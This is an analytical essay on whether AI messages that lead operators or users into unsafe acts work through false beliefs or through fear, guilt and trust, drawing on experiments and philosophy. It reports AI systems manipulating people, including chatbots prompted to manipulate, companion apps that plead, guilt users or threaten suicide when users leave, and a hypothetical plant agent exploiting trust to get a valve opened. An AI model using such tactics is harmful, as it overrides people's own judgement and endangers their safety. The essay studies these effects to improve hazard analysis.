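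A comparison between strategies also can't show what they have in common. The least effective one still added 16.2 points, about two-thirds of the gain from the most effective. Perhaps all eight conversations left people with the same belief, for example that the petition was respectable and worth a minute of their time. That belief could explain most of the signatures without showing up in the correlations, because it would hardly vary between strategies. The shared cause could just as well be a polite request that people found awkward to refuse.

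### What the ratings leave out

A rating of support is a poor measure of what someone believes to be true. A participant may learn a lot during the conversation about how farmers house mother pigs, yet rate the petition about them at six both before and after. Another may go from four to six because the AI was pleasant to talk to. To find out whether a message put a false belief into someone's process model, an analyst needs a question with a right answer, such as how many farms use a certain kind of crate. The question about learning comes closer than the attitude scale, but it doesn't measure what people learned or whether it was correct.

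Beliefs about the action matter at least as much as beliefs about the cause. Someone may agree with a petition but ignore it because petitions seem pointless, then sign after hearing that an earlier one changed the law. Their attitude to the cause hasn't changed, and they may have learned little about the issue, but they signed because of a new belief about petitions. If the story about the earlier petition was false, belief-based classification can put it under false beliefs about how the process behaves.

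Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked participants in the second experiment how strongly they had experienced each strategy's intended mechanism, including the feeling that their action would make a difference. Each strategy generally scored highest on its own mechanism, which suggests that the models followed their instructions and that participants noticed. But having that feeling during a conversation is a loose measure of believing that the action would make a difference. A better measure would be people's estimates of the petition's chances with and without another thousand signatures.

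### People who already agreed

In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues separated participants who had strongly supported the petition from the start, rating it above five out of seven, from everyone else. The increase in signing came mainly from the strong supporters, while attitudes changed mainly among the other participants. A further check suggested that this was not just because strong supporters' ratings had little room to rise. The researchers compare the pattern to political scientists' distinction between persuasion, which changes people's minds, and mobilisation, which gets people who already agree to act.

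This may be the most useful result for hazard analysis. If an operator already wants to finish the night's transfers, an agent may get them to open the valve just by asking for a promise or helping them plan the next ten minutes. An analyst who looks only for claims that could change the operator's mind would miss these messages.

However, signing a petition differs from opening valve 3 over a full tank. The supporters who signed were acting in line with what they knew and wanted. The facts gave them no particular reason to refuse, and signing took little effort, as the researchers acknowledge. An operator who knows that the tank is full has an excellent reason to refuse, and a nudge that turns agreement into a signature may be far too weak to overcome it. So the experiments make it likely that messages can change what people do without changing their opinions, but they do not show that messages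 can get people to do what they know is dangerous.

### Manipulative messages

Google DeepMind researchers measured both attitudes and actions in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). The topic was a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. One group discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, which was explicitly instructed to use manipulative techniques towards a hidden goal. A second group talked to the model when it had the hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards and did not talk to an AI.

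A language model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, false promises, pressure to conform, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the model with manipulative instructions and in 8.8% of replies from the model without them. The higher rate made little difference to what people did. By the study's counts, about 34% of those who read the cards signed a petition on the side they had been steered towards, compared with 39% of those who talked to the model without manipulative instructions and 40% of those who talked to the model with them.

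Akbulut and colleagues call their first set of measures "belief", but these are ratings of support for a policy, preferences between two supplements, and divisions of a hypothetical sum between two funds, not beliefs about facts. The design also ties actions to attitudes. In the policy task, the petition always matched the participant's final opinion, so nobody who ended up against the AI's position could be counted as acting on that position. In the other two tasks, the actions concerned whichever option the participant had come to prefer. Talking to the manipulative model made people more likely to switch supplements, from 46% to 55%, but hardly more likely to pay for a trial of the one they chose. That is not surprising, since someone who switches has no obvious reason to want a trial more than before.

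Fear and guilt gave the most striking result. Policy conversations that contained these appeals tended to show less change in both attitudes and actions, while attacks on an out-group, and attempts to sow doubt about other people and institutions, went with more change in attitudes. On its face this suggests that an analyst can worry less about frightening messages. There are several reasons not to draw that conclusion:

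- The researchers did not assign the cues at random. A model may resort to guilt when a participant is already resisting, in which case the resistance explains both the cue and the failure.
- They tested many correlations without adjusting for the number of tests, as they make clear.
- The judge agreed with people about clear examples but had an accuracy of only 57% on a set of hard ones.
- They defined an appeal to fear as one that exaggerates a real danger or invents a new one. A warning about valve 3 that is true in every particular, and worded to frighten, would not count.

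The definition matters most here because an exaggerated danger is a false claim, which belief-based classification already covers. These correlations don't settle whether it misses the effects of true warnings. The petition experiment comes a little closer to settling this, because it assigned emotional appeals at random and found that they increased signing. But those appeals targeted empathy and outrage, the model was free to state falsehoods while making them, and the comparison group chatted about an unrelated topic.

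### A pound for charity and a bar of soap

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured real donations in their last experiment. Participants talked either with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, or with one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

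The AI had instructions to use only one strategy, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Its large effect on action may well have come from beliefs, though beliefs about the donor's own impact rather than about the cause. The experiment cannot confirm this, because no second group heard the same model use a different strategy. Participants rated their conversation partner on the seven mechanisms from the petition study, and the AI scored higher than the canvassers on all of them. Its biggest leads were on if-then planning and commitment, ahead of information about impact. The model may have asked for plans and pledges despite its instructions. Alternatively, the researchers suggest that people who feel generally convinced may give high ratings to everything, which would make the mechanism ratings in the petition study less informative too.

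The effect on giving also faded. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus and could no longer detect any influence from either the AI or the canvassers. Fading hardly matters when the aim is to get an operator to open a valve, because the operator has to open it only once.

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, measured something closer to factual belief. They assigned 576 people in the US to a spoken conversation about sustainability with one of four animated characters, a typed conversation with a chatbot, or no conversation. One character, a beluga whale, described changes in its Arctic home. Participants then chose between pairs of equally priced products, such as soap with more or less packaging, in a simulated shop. They were also asked how serious they thought climate change was and how near its effects were.

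Each of the four characters led people to choose 0.4 to 0.6 more low-packaging products, out of four, than people chose without a conversation. The typed chatbot made no difference. None of the conversations detectably changed people's climate beliefs, and only the whale improved general attitudes towards green consumption compared with no conversation. The characters and the chatbot had the same environmental facts available, so a voice and a face seem to have changed what people chose without changing what they believed.

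But people's choice of soap depends less on how serious they think climate change is than on which wrapper they think does less harm, and the climate questions did not cover wrappers. People who spent five minutes talking to a whale may have learned more about packaging than people who typed. They may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Nobody received any soap, and there was no effect on donations to a climate cause, which would have come out of participants' bonuses.

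### A correction before the signature

None of these experiments applied the correction test, but researchers could adapt the petition study to do so. After the conversation, half the participants would read a short note correcting every false claim the AI had made about the issue, the organisation and the petition's chances. The other half would read an unrelated note of the same length, to control for the effect of the pause. Everyone could then sign the petition if they chose.

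If the correction removed most of the gain from information about the issue but hardly any of the gain from commitment escalation, false beliefs would be a poor explanation of the second gain. If it reduced both by the same proportion, false claims might explain nearly all of the pledge's effect. The researchers would also need to ask factual questions after the correction, since some people will not read or believe it, and their signatures could otherwise be mistaken for evidence that beliefs did not matter. The most informative participants would be those who had pledged to sign, then accepted that the AI had exaggerated what the petition could achieve, and signed anyway. They would resemble the operator who knows that tank B is full and opens the valve to keep a promise, though with much less at stake.

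## Does a message that arouses fear or guilt work through a belief?

The second of the seven valve messages is an accurate warning about delay, worded to frighten. Suppose it tells the operator that the unit upstream may overheat if the transfer waits until morning, and that the last person who was beside it when it overheated spent four months in a burns ward. The operator then opens valve 3 over a full tank. Classifying the message by belief requires identifying a mistaken belief behind this act, although the message contained no mistake.

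The petition study and Google DeepMind's study do not settle whether a message that arouses fear or guilt works through a belief, because neither established what an emotional appeal did to its readers. For that, we have to turn to older work on what fear is.

### Fear as a judgement of danger

In philosophy, judgement theories of emotion, also called cognitivism, hold that fear is itself a kind of belief. Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum are their best-known modern defenders. On this view, to fear the overheating unit is to judge that it threatens something one cares about, and to feel guilty is to judge that one has done wrong. A racing heart may come with the judgement, but the judgement is what makes the state fear rather than anger.

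There are good reasons to think that emotions are judgements. They are about something, and they usually respond to evidence. An operator who fears the unit and then learns that it shut down an hour ago will normally stop being afraid. If fear is a judgement, any message that arouses it also produces a belief, and an analyst can always ask whether that belief is true. But part of the judgement concerns value, and no gauge reading could show that "Burns like that would be terrible" is false.

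Health psychologists also explain fear appeals mainly through beliefs. These messages try to frighten people by stressing the harm that will follow if they ignore some advice. In Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, people first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. Otherwise, they judge whether the advice would work and whether they could follow it. People who believe both act to reduce the danger, while those who doubt either try to reduce their fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject or dismissing the message as scaremongering.

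This suits belief-based classification because the operator could be wrong on any of these four points. They might overestimate how severe the burns would be, how likely overheating is, how well an open valve prevents it, or their own ability to close the valve in time.

### How well fear appeals work

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Fear appeals raised a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations (*d* = 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the appeal would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 58% of the time, against 50% if the appeal did nothing. The effect is modest but dependable, and the researchers identified no circumstances in which fear appeals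 backfired.

Some of the details support Witte's model. Appeals worked better when they assured people that the advice would help or that they could follow it, and when they described the harm as both severe and likely to affect them. They also worked better when they recommended doing something once rather than repeatedly.

Other details are harder to interpret. One message in this literature states that one woman in fourteen will develop breast cancer, and a stronger version adds "You also run that risk!" A woman who has accepted the statistic learns no new fact from the addition. Yet the meta-analysis supported the prediction that stressing personal risk, without stressing severity, changes intentions and behaviour but not attitudes. Perhaps readers had never applied the statistic to themselves and so did gain a belief, or perhaps the addition only made a known risk feel closer.

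The meta-analysis can't distinguish between these explanations, because only 71 of its 248 studies measured fear, typically just to check that the frightening version had frightened people. Tannenbaum and colleagues say that they tested the effect of frightening content rather than of fear. A message that depicts a severe and likely harm often also gives people more information about it, so some of the 0.29 effect may come from information that influenced people who were never very frightened.

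### Knowing better and being afraid anyway

The standard objection to judgement theories is that people can fear things they judge to be harmless. D'Arms and Jacobson (2003), in *The significance of recalcitrant emotion (or, anti-quasijudgmentalism)*, call an emotion recalcitrant when it persists even though the person's judgement is in tension with it. iCog's *The cognitive impenetrability of recalcitrant emotions* gives the example of fearing a neighbour's dog that you judge to be harmless. In Benbaji's *How is recalcitrant emotion possible?* (2013), Jane was bitten by a dog as a child and now fears a puppy that she knows poses no danger.

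If fear is a judgement of danger, Jane judges both that the puppy is dangerous and that it isn't. *Navigating recalcitrant emotions* (Grzankowski, 2020) describes this charge of contradictory beliefs as the familiar problem for cognitivism, and adds that critics have also found problems with the perceptual theories that succeeded it. On those theories, fear is more like seeing something as dangerous. Two lines in an optical illusion can still look unequal after you have measured them, but that doesn't mean you hold two beliefs about their length.

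Whichever account of Jane's fear is right, classifying messages by belief doesn't show an analyst what to fix. If she has contradictory beliefs, the analyst can list the false one, but telling her the truth doesn't remove it because she already believes the truth. If her fear is like an illusion, she has no false belief to list, so the classification misses the fear.

However, a fear that outlasts correction doesn't necessarily control what the person does. Grzankowski gives the example of people who fear rollercoasters despite knowing they aren't dangerous. Many such people still ride them. The correction test is whether the unsafe act would stop once the belief was corrected, so a fear that persists counts against the belief-based scheme only if it still causes the act.

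### When fear ignores the odds

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) reviewed evidence that people's emotional reactions to a risk can differ from their assessment of it, and that when the two differ, the emotion often determines what people do. It mentions people with anxiety disorders, who typically know that they have little to fear in the situations they find difficult, but whose fear may still keep them from leaving the house.

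An anticipated emotion, such as regret, is one that a person expects to feel later, and it enters the decision as a prediction. An operator who thinks "I'll feel awful if that unit overheats" holds a belief, which could be wrong. An anticipatory emotion, such as dread, is one that the person feels now. An operator who feels sick at the thought of the burns ward may not be predicting anything.

According to the risk-as-feelings hypothesis, dread and judgement respond to different things. Dread depends on how vividly a person can picture the outcome and how soon it would happen, but only weakly on its probability. In several experiments, researchers told people their probability of receiving an electric shock at the end of a countdown. Heart rate and skin conductance rose with the expected strength of the shock, but the stated probability made no difference unless it was zero.

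Loewenstein and colleagues report the same result from an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, in which people stated the most they would pay to avoid a bad outcome.

| Outcome to avoid | Price at a 1% chance | Price at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A brief, painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

In many theories of choice, the value of avoiding an outcome is its badness *v* multiplied by a weight *w*(*p*) that depends on its probability *p*. Since *v* is the same at both probabilities, dividing the price at 1% by the price at 99% gives the ratio of the weights, *w*(0.01)/*w*(0.99). This ratio is 1/18, or about 0.06, for the $20 loss and 7/10, or 0.7, for the shock. People knew the probability in both cases, but a 1% chance of a shock counted for 70% as much as a 99% chance.

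This looks like an effect on decisions without changing beliefs, although fear is not the only possible explanation. Everyone knows what $20 is worth, but few people have ever had to put a price on a shock, and someone with no idea what to pay may name a middling figure however likely the shock is.

As evidence that vividness matters, Loewenstein and colleagues cite people who would pay more for travel insurance covering death from "terrorist acts" than for insurance covering death from all possible causes, which include terrorism. No consistent set of probabilities can justify that. But the word "terrorist" may have raised people's estimate of the danger, in which case the effect involved a belief. Research on floods and earthquakes addresses this objection better. People who have been through one, or know someone who has, are much more likely to buy insurance, and the effect remains after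 statistical adjustment for how likely they think another disaster is.

People can also fail to act on a belief when they lack the emotion that usually accompanies it. In a card game devised by Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, two decks paid $100 a card and two paid $50, but the $100 decks also contained occasional losses large enough to make them a bad bet. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, kept returning to the $100 decks and often went bankrupt, although they reportedly understood the game and badly wanted to win. Experienced healthy players showed a skin response before drawing from a $100 deck, and the patients did not. Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the injuries may have affected more than fear. Still, the result suggests that a true belief may lead to a sensible act only with the help of an emotion.

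### Three routes to valve 3

A frightening message could therefore lead to an act in three ways:

- A belief causes an emotion, which causes the act.
- An emotion distorts a belief, and the distorted belief causes the act.
- An emotion changes the person's attention, haste or weighting of outcomes, and leaves their beliefs alone.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how the correction test treats each of them. Suppose the harm from an overheated unit is 50 and the harm from an injury beside tank B is 40. The true chance of overheating is 10% if the operator delays the transfer, and the true chance of an injury is 50% if the operator opens valve 3 over the full tank. The expected harm is then 0.1 × 50 = 5 for waiting and 0.5 × 40 = 20 for opening the valve, so the operator ought to wait.

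| Route | Harm the operator sees in waiting | Harm the operator sees in opening | Act | Act after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief causes fear | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | 0, having lost track of the level | Opens | Waits (5 against 20) |
| Fear distorts belief | 0.5 × 50 = 25 | 20 | Opens | Waits (5 against 20) |
| Fear changes weight | 5 × 0.1 × 50 = 25 | 20 | Opens | Opens (25 against 20) |

In the first row, the message worked through a belief, but the belief was true. The correction works by giving the operator the level, which they had lost track of before the warning arrived.

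Belief-based classification suits the second row very well, because the operator has come to think that overheating is five times as likely as it is. Every sentence in the message is true, so checking it for errors would find nothing, but classifying it by the belief it produces catches the problem. There is evidence that emotions can raise people's estimates of risk. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Johnson and Tversky in which people who had read sad newspaper articles gave higher estimates of the risk of death from causes such as floods and disease than people who had read happy ones. If the operator is still frightened after a correction, though, the estimate may rise again.

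In the third row, the operator believes everything the analyst believes but opens the valve anyway, because the burns ward counts for five times its share in the decision. The act alone would not distinguish this operator from the one above. Asking for an estimate of the chance of overheating could, and an answer of "one in ten" would point to the weighting. A study by Shiv and Huber suggests that ordinary choices can work like this. People chose between two products, one worse on a dull feature, such as price, and the other worse on a worrying one, such as a computer's power protection. Thinking about their feelings made people give the worrying feature more weight, but not when they had been told to avoid mental imagery.

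Attention and haste are harder to classify than weight. An operator absorbed in the warning may know that tank B is full, and could say so if asked, but not think of it while reaching for the valve. Saying "Tank B is full" would then stop the act by reminding the operator, not by teaching anything new. A hasty operator may skip the second level check and rely on an old reading. In that case a false belief does precede the act, but haste produced the belief.

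Loewenstein and colleagues report that fear and anxiety tend to favour cautious choices. But both of the operator's options are dangerous, and a cautious operator will avoid whichever danger is easier to picture. A message that describes the burns ward and doesn't mention tank B therefore determines which danger the operator avoids.

The remedies differ too. Stating the odds beside every warning should help with distorted beliefs but do little about weight. Having somebody else decide is more promising for weight. Eisenberg, Baron and Seligman, whose work Loewenstein and colleagues also review, found that more anxious people avoided risk more in their own choices, but not when choosing for another person. A colleague who has not read the warning might be an even better choice.

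### Guilt at the exit

The best evidence on guilt in messages from AI systems comes from companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how these apps reply when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations per app, exchanging four pairs of messages with the chatbot before saying goodbye. In five popular apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. A sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental wellbeing, used none.

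The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 US adults. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie, said goodbye, and received either a neutral farewell or one of the manipulative replies. They could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. For each tactic, the researchers also read 50 conversations in which the person had written back and sorted the person's responses into categories, placing some in more than one.

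| Jessie's reply | Average stay (seconds) | Curious | Polite | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 15.9 | – | – | – |
| There is one more thing to say (fear of missing out) | 97.8 | 100% | 22.4% | 4.1% |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63.3 | 13.0% | 43.5% | 32.6% |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55.1 | 23.9% | 39.1% | 10.9% |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 43.1 | 10.6% | 55.3% | 6.4% |
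| Needs the user and begs them not to go | 41.7 | 2.1% | 54.2% | 20.8% |

People stayed longer after every tactic than after the neutral goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they felt when they read the reply, and tested statistically whether those feelings accounted for the extra engagement. Curiosity accounted for it when the reply promised one more thing. Anger helped to explain why people wrote more messages and words after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the extra engagement.

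A message written to arouse guilt kept people in the conversation, but guilt did not appear to play a part. De Freitas and colleagues had thought this possible, because guilt usually needs a closer relationship than can form in 15 minutes. The emotion a message appeals to is therefore a poor guide to how the message works.

Two features of the experiment call for some caution about the size of the effects. Participants said goodbye because the experiment told them to, so they could stay without going against their own wish to leave. The neutral reply also closed the conversation, whereas the promise of one more thing practically required an answer. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, that promise worked equally well after 5 minutes of chat and after 15, which again suggests that its effect depends little on attachment.

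Fear of missing out is the easiest tactic to restate as a belief. People stayed because they thought Jessie had something to tell them. If they had known that the program had nothing to tell them and would invent something when asked, many would presumably have left. According to a talk abstract on the same research in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), curiosity has less effect on people who perceive an intent to manipulate them. That belief protects them, but its absence is not what makes other people curious.

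More than half of the people who answered the pleading message did so politely, and one reassured Jessie that it had been "more than enough". All of them knew that they were talking to an AI. If they were following the ordinary rule against walking out on somebody who is upset, they were applying a good rule where it serves no purpose. But nobody asked whether they thought Jessie could be hurt, and some may have suspected that it could.

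### Users who know it is software

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, looked at the same behaviour outside the laboratory. They told the chatbots in five widely used companion apps that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Most of the chatbots expressed sadness or asked for a justification, and one begged them to stay. These were single messages, so they confirm that the practice continues but do not show how common it is.

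For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chat histories. The relationships lasted between a month and two years, long enough for guilt to develop, and participants described feeling obliged to look after their companions. One participant's companion kept asking whether she loved him, so she kept swearing that she did.

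A doubtful belief was plainly involved for some of them. The same participant thought a companion might be afraid of being ignored and might feel alive only while talking to the user. Another concluded that her companion "probably really did love me" after he assured her that he would find her in the real world. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports similar evidence from chat logs, in which messages where a chatbot misrepresented its own sentience tended to come before longer conversations. This is only a correlation, and people who are already attached may be the ones who prompt such messages.

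Others had no false belief to correct. One man said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, "but I still feel that she exists". The distinction matters for regulation, because many US state bills on chatbots would require regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine, which are corrections in the sense used here. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that almost all users already know this and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond. If Luria is right, the reminders will mostly repeat what people know, and a rule against chatbots pleading with users not to leave would have more effect.

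In Chen and Hiniker's interviews, one user described a companion that threatened suicide when she wanted to break up. She said that it scared her a lot although "it's not a real person". She already knew that, so correcting her beliefs would not have prevented the fear. In her case the fear did not keep her in the relationship, which she had left by the time of the interview, but she said she is now afraid to try another one like it.

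## Is trust in an AI system a belief about its reliability or a feeling?

In the third of the seven valve messages, an agent that has given the operator weeks of friendly support asks the operator to open valve 3. Suppose the agent has been good company on night shifts, has asked how the operator's daughter did in her exams, and has usually been right about the plant. Tank B is full, but the operator opens the valve without looking at the tank's gauge.

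Most people would say the operator trusted the agent. If that trust was an opinion about how often the agent is right, it was a belief about another controller, and the process model can include it. If it was closer to affection, correcting the operator's opinion of how often the agent is right might make no difference.

### Trust as a belief

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers regard trust as reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what else it requires. To rely on something is to plan on its happening, as people do when they rely on an alarm clock to go off.

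Russell Hardin defines trust as a reasonable expectation that other people will treat your interests as part of their own because they want to keep the relationship going. A rational person makes a rough estimate of someone's trustworthiness and corrects it as evidence comes in. An operator should treat a gauge in much the same way, so Hardin's account of trust fits easily into the process model.

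The encyclopedia objects that Hardin describes reliability rather than trustworthiness. Its example is an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants them around to daydream about. He is predictable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. The objection is a serious problem for a theory of trustworthiness but a smaller one for hazard analysis, because the analyst wants to know what the operator expected of the agent.

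Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, defends a stricter, "purist's" view, on which you trust someone to do something only to the extent that you believe they will do it. She argues that people cannot believe something for reasons they think have no bearing on whether it is true. If your doubts would hurt a colleague's feelings, that can be a reason to act as if you trusted the colleague to keep a promise, but it cannot be a reason for trust itself, because it has no bearing on whether they will keep it.

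In her example, you have a dinner appointment with someone and learn that all of that person's friends are celebrating elsewhere that evening. You doubt that the person will come, but you go to the restaurant anyway. The person does come and, on hearing the story, is more bothered by your doubt than impressed by your decision to go.

Hieronymi's view seems to support belief-based classification only because it narrows the meaning of "trust". Suppose the operator doubts the agent but opens the valve anyway, because refusing would feel ungrateful after all those nights. Hieronymi calls this "entrusting", which she considers less than full trust. The analyst still has to explain why the operator acted unsafely without any mistaken confidence in the agent.

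### Trust as a stance or a feeling

Richard Holton would probably say that this operator did trust the agent. He discusses a drama-class exercise in which one person stands in a circle with eyes closed and falls backwards for the others to catch. Holton argues that you can decide to trust them even if you are very unsure that they will catch you. This differs from a gamble because you take a "participant stance" towards them, which means you treat them as responsible people and are ready to feel betrayed if they let you fall.

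Hieronymi replies that you could be doing one of two things when you decide to fall. You may be deciding whether the others will catch you. If you conclude they will, any fear that remains is irrational and you can try to overcome it. Or you may stay in doubt and fall for another reason, such as the good of the group. In that case the fear is reasonable, and you have decided the risk is worth taking.

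Annette Baier drew the contrast between betrayal and disappointment. A broken alarm clock disappoints you, but a friend can betray you because, Baier argues, you were counting on the friend's goodwill. In 1996 Karen Jones developed this into an account of trust as an affective attitude, a feeling toward someone that shapes how you see and treat them. For Jones, trusting people means being optimistic about their goodwill and competence, and expecting them to respond well to the thought that you are counting on them.

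Jones's account has the advantage of explaining why trust resists evidence. Emotions direct attention towards facts that support them. Someone furious with their mother notices everything that justifies the anger and overlooks the rest until the anger passes. In the same way, a person who trusts their brother not to harm anyone will resist evidence that he has. Jones later called this "affective looping", because the feeling gives the person grounds to keep feeling it.

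Arnon Keren's explanation keeps belief at the centre. He thinks that trusting people involves believing that they are trustworthy and also responding to reasons against taking precautions, such as monitoring them or weighing the evidence about them. An operator could therefore leave the gauge unread because of a belief about the agent, without any affection for it. The valve example alone cannot show whether Jones or Keren is right. But on both accounts trust affects what the operator finds out next as well as what they think now, and a list of mistaken beliefs leaves out the effect on what they find out.

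### Trusting a machine

If trust requires the possibility of betrayal, people may only be able to rely on machines, not trust them. The encyclopedia suggests that most philosophers would accept talk of trusting robots only if such trust shared important features with trust between people. Baier's account is hard for an AI agent to satisfy because it requires goodwill. Katherine Hawley's is easier. She holds that to trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and will do it, whatever their motive. She also holds that a commitment can come with a role. An agent whose role is to report tank levels might therefore qualify, although one could argue that the commitment belongs to the company that supplied it.

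In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people come to rely on machines, Lee and See (2004) point out that although loyalty and benevolence are central to trust between people, automation has no intentions of its own. It does embody its designers' intentions, and people may attribute motives to it as it becomes more sophisticated, particularly if it can speak.

In one experiment they describe, participants running a simulated pasteurisation plant could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another operator. Both were in fact the same controller. Trust was more closely related to the decision to delegate when people thought they were dealing with a machine. When they thought they were dealing with a person, they also considered how trustworthy they themselves seemed to others. People evidently do not treat a machine exactly as they would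 a colleague, but the controller in this experiment did not converse with them.

For hazard analysis, what people feel matters more than whether their feelings are appropriate. An operator could grow attached to a friendly agent, as some of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees did. The operator could then take Holton's stance towards it and feel betrayed by it, even if doing so were a mistake.

### Trust that matches performance

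Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They argue that trust should match what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

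Calibration is the match between trust and capability. Lee and See add two finer measures. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes, and specificity is how much trust distinguishes between functions or occasions. Suppose the agent is right 99% of the time about tank levels and 71% of the time about how fast tanks will drain. An operator who expects it to be right 85% of the time about both is well calibrated on average, but will trust it too much whenever it predicts that a tank will drain in time.

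Lee and See call trust "ultimately" an affective response, though they think people should base it on facts about what the automation does, how it works, and why its designers built it. In their model, trust comes between belief and action: beliefs lead to an attitude, the attitude to an intention, and the intention to behaviour. In the model, trust also affects which information people select and how they interpret it, which is close to Jones's view. Lee and See think that feeling influences analysis more than analysis influences feeling, and they warn that making information available will not ensure appropriate trust.

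A general tendency to trust machines is a separate matter. In a study that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures in one condition, compared with 18.7% for the other participants. A plant that hired only operators who were suspicious of automation might therefore miss more failures.

### Measuring the two kinds

Psychologists follow McAllister in distinguishing cognition-based trust, which rests on reasoned judgements of competence and reliability, from affect-based trust, which rests on emotional bonds and care. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) applies this distinction to the AI models behind chatbots, and reports that earlier research found the two kinds highly correlated but distinguishable. It also cites an experiment with social robots in which the topic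 of conversation influenced affect-based trust, while the robot's mistakes influenced cognition-based trust.

That result suggests how an agent could keep an operator's trust after a series of errors. Misreporting a level would lower the operator's opinion of the agent's competence, but the conversations about the daughter's exams would still support the bond. But the result came from an experiment with robots, and weeks of night shifts might strengthen or weaken the link between the two kinds of trust.

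Warmth could also work through belief. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) predicts that human-like design will increase cognitive trust and so make people see less risk, although it also notes that some human-like features may make an AI adviser seem less competent. If the prediction holds for the valve agent, the agent's friendliness leads the operator to overestimate its competence. That is a false belief about another controller, so belief-based classification covers it.

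A single trust score can hide these differences. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) compared financial advice written in the style of an AI with advice in the style of an online community. People judged the community-style message more favourably and considered it safer, but thought its source was less knowledgeable. These differences largely cancelled out, and trust in the two styles did not differ significantly.

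The high correlation also makes it hard to establish whether each kind of trust separately leads people to follow advice. Suppose a researcher uses both scores to predict who will follow a recommendation. If the scores have a correlation of *r*, the standard error of each estimated effect is larger than it would be with uncorrelated scores by a factor of

1/√(1 − *r*²)

With a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, so the researcher needs about 2.8 times as many participants for the same precision. A better experiment would vary the agent's warmth and accuracy separately. Each participant would work with an agent that was either warm or curt, and either accurate or error-prone, and the agent would then recommend something wrong. If more people complied with the warm agent than with the curt one, and they had not rated it as more accurate, that would be good evidence for an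 effect of feeling.

Researchers would have to record what people did as well as how they felt, because how much people trust a system can differ from how much they rely on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that someone may have little trust in a system but have to rely on it anyway. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier findings that people may accept AI advice despite reservations about the system, and that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make them check its reasoning less carefully. Chat logs are a poor substitute for an experiment here because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they show what users say next but not most of their private beliefs or later decisions.

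### Following a robot through the smoke

The best-known experiment on trusting a machine too much is *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, by Paul Robinette and colleagues. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the volunteers were mostly college students and did not know the study's real purpose. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

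The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, directing them towards an exit at the back of the building. They could instead leave the way they had come in, through a doorway with exit signs.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 participants in its main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. If one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.8¹³) that none of those 13 would refuse. The experiment therefore establishes that most people in this situation will follow the robot, but not that nearly everyone will.

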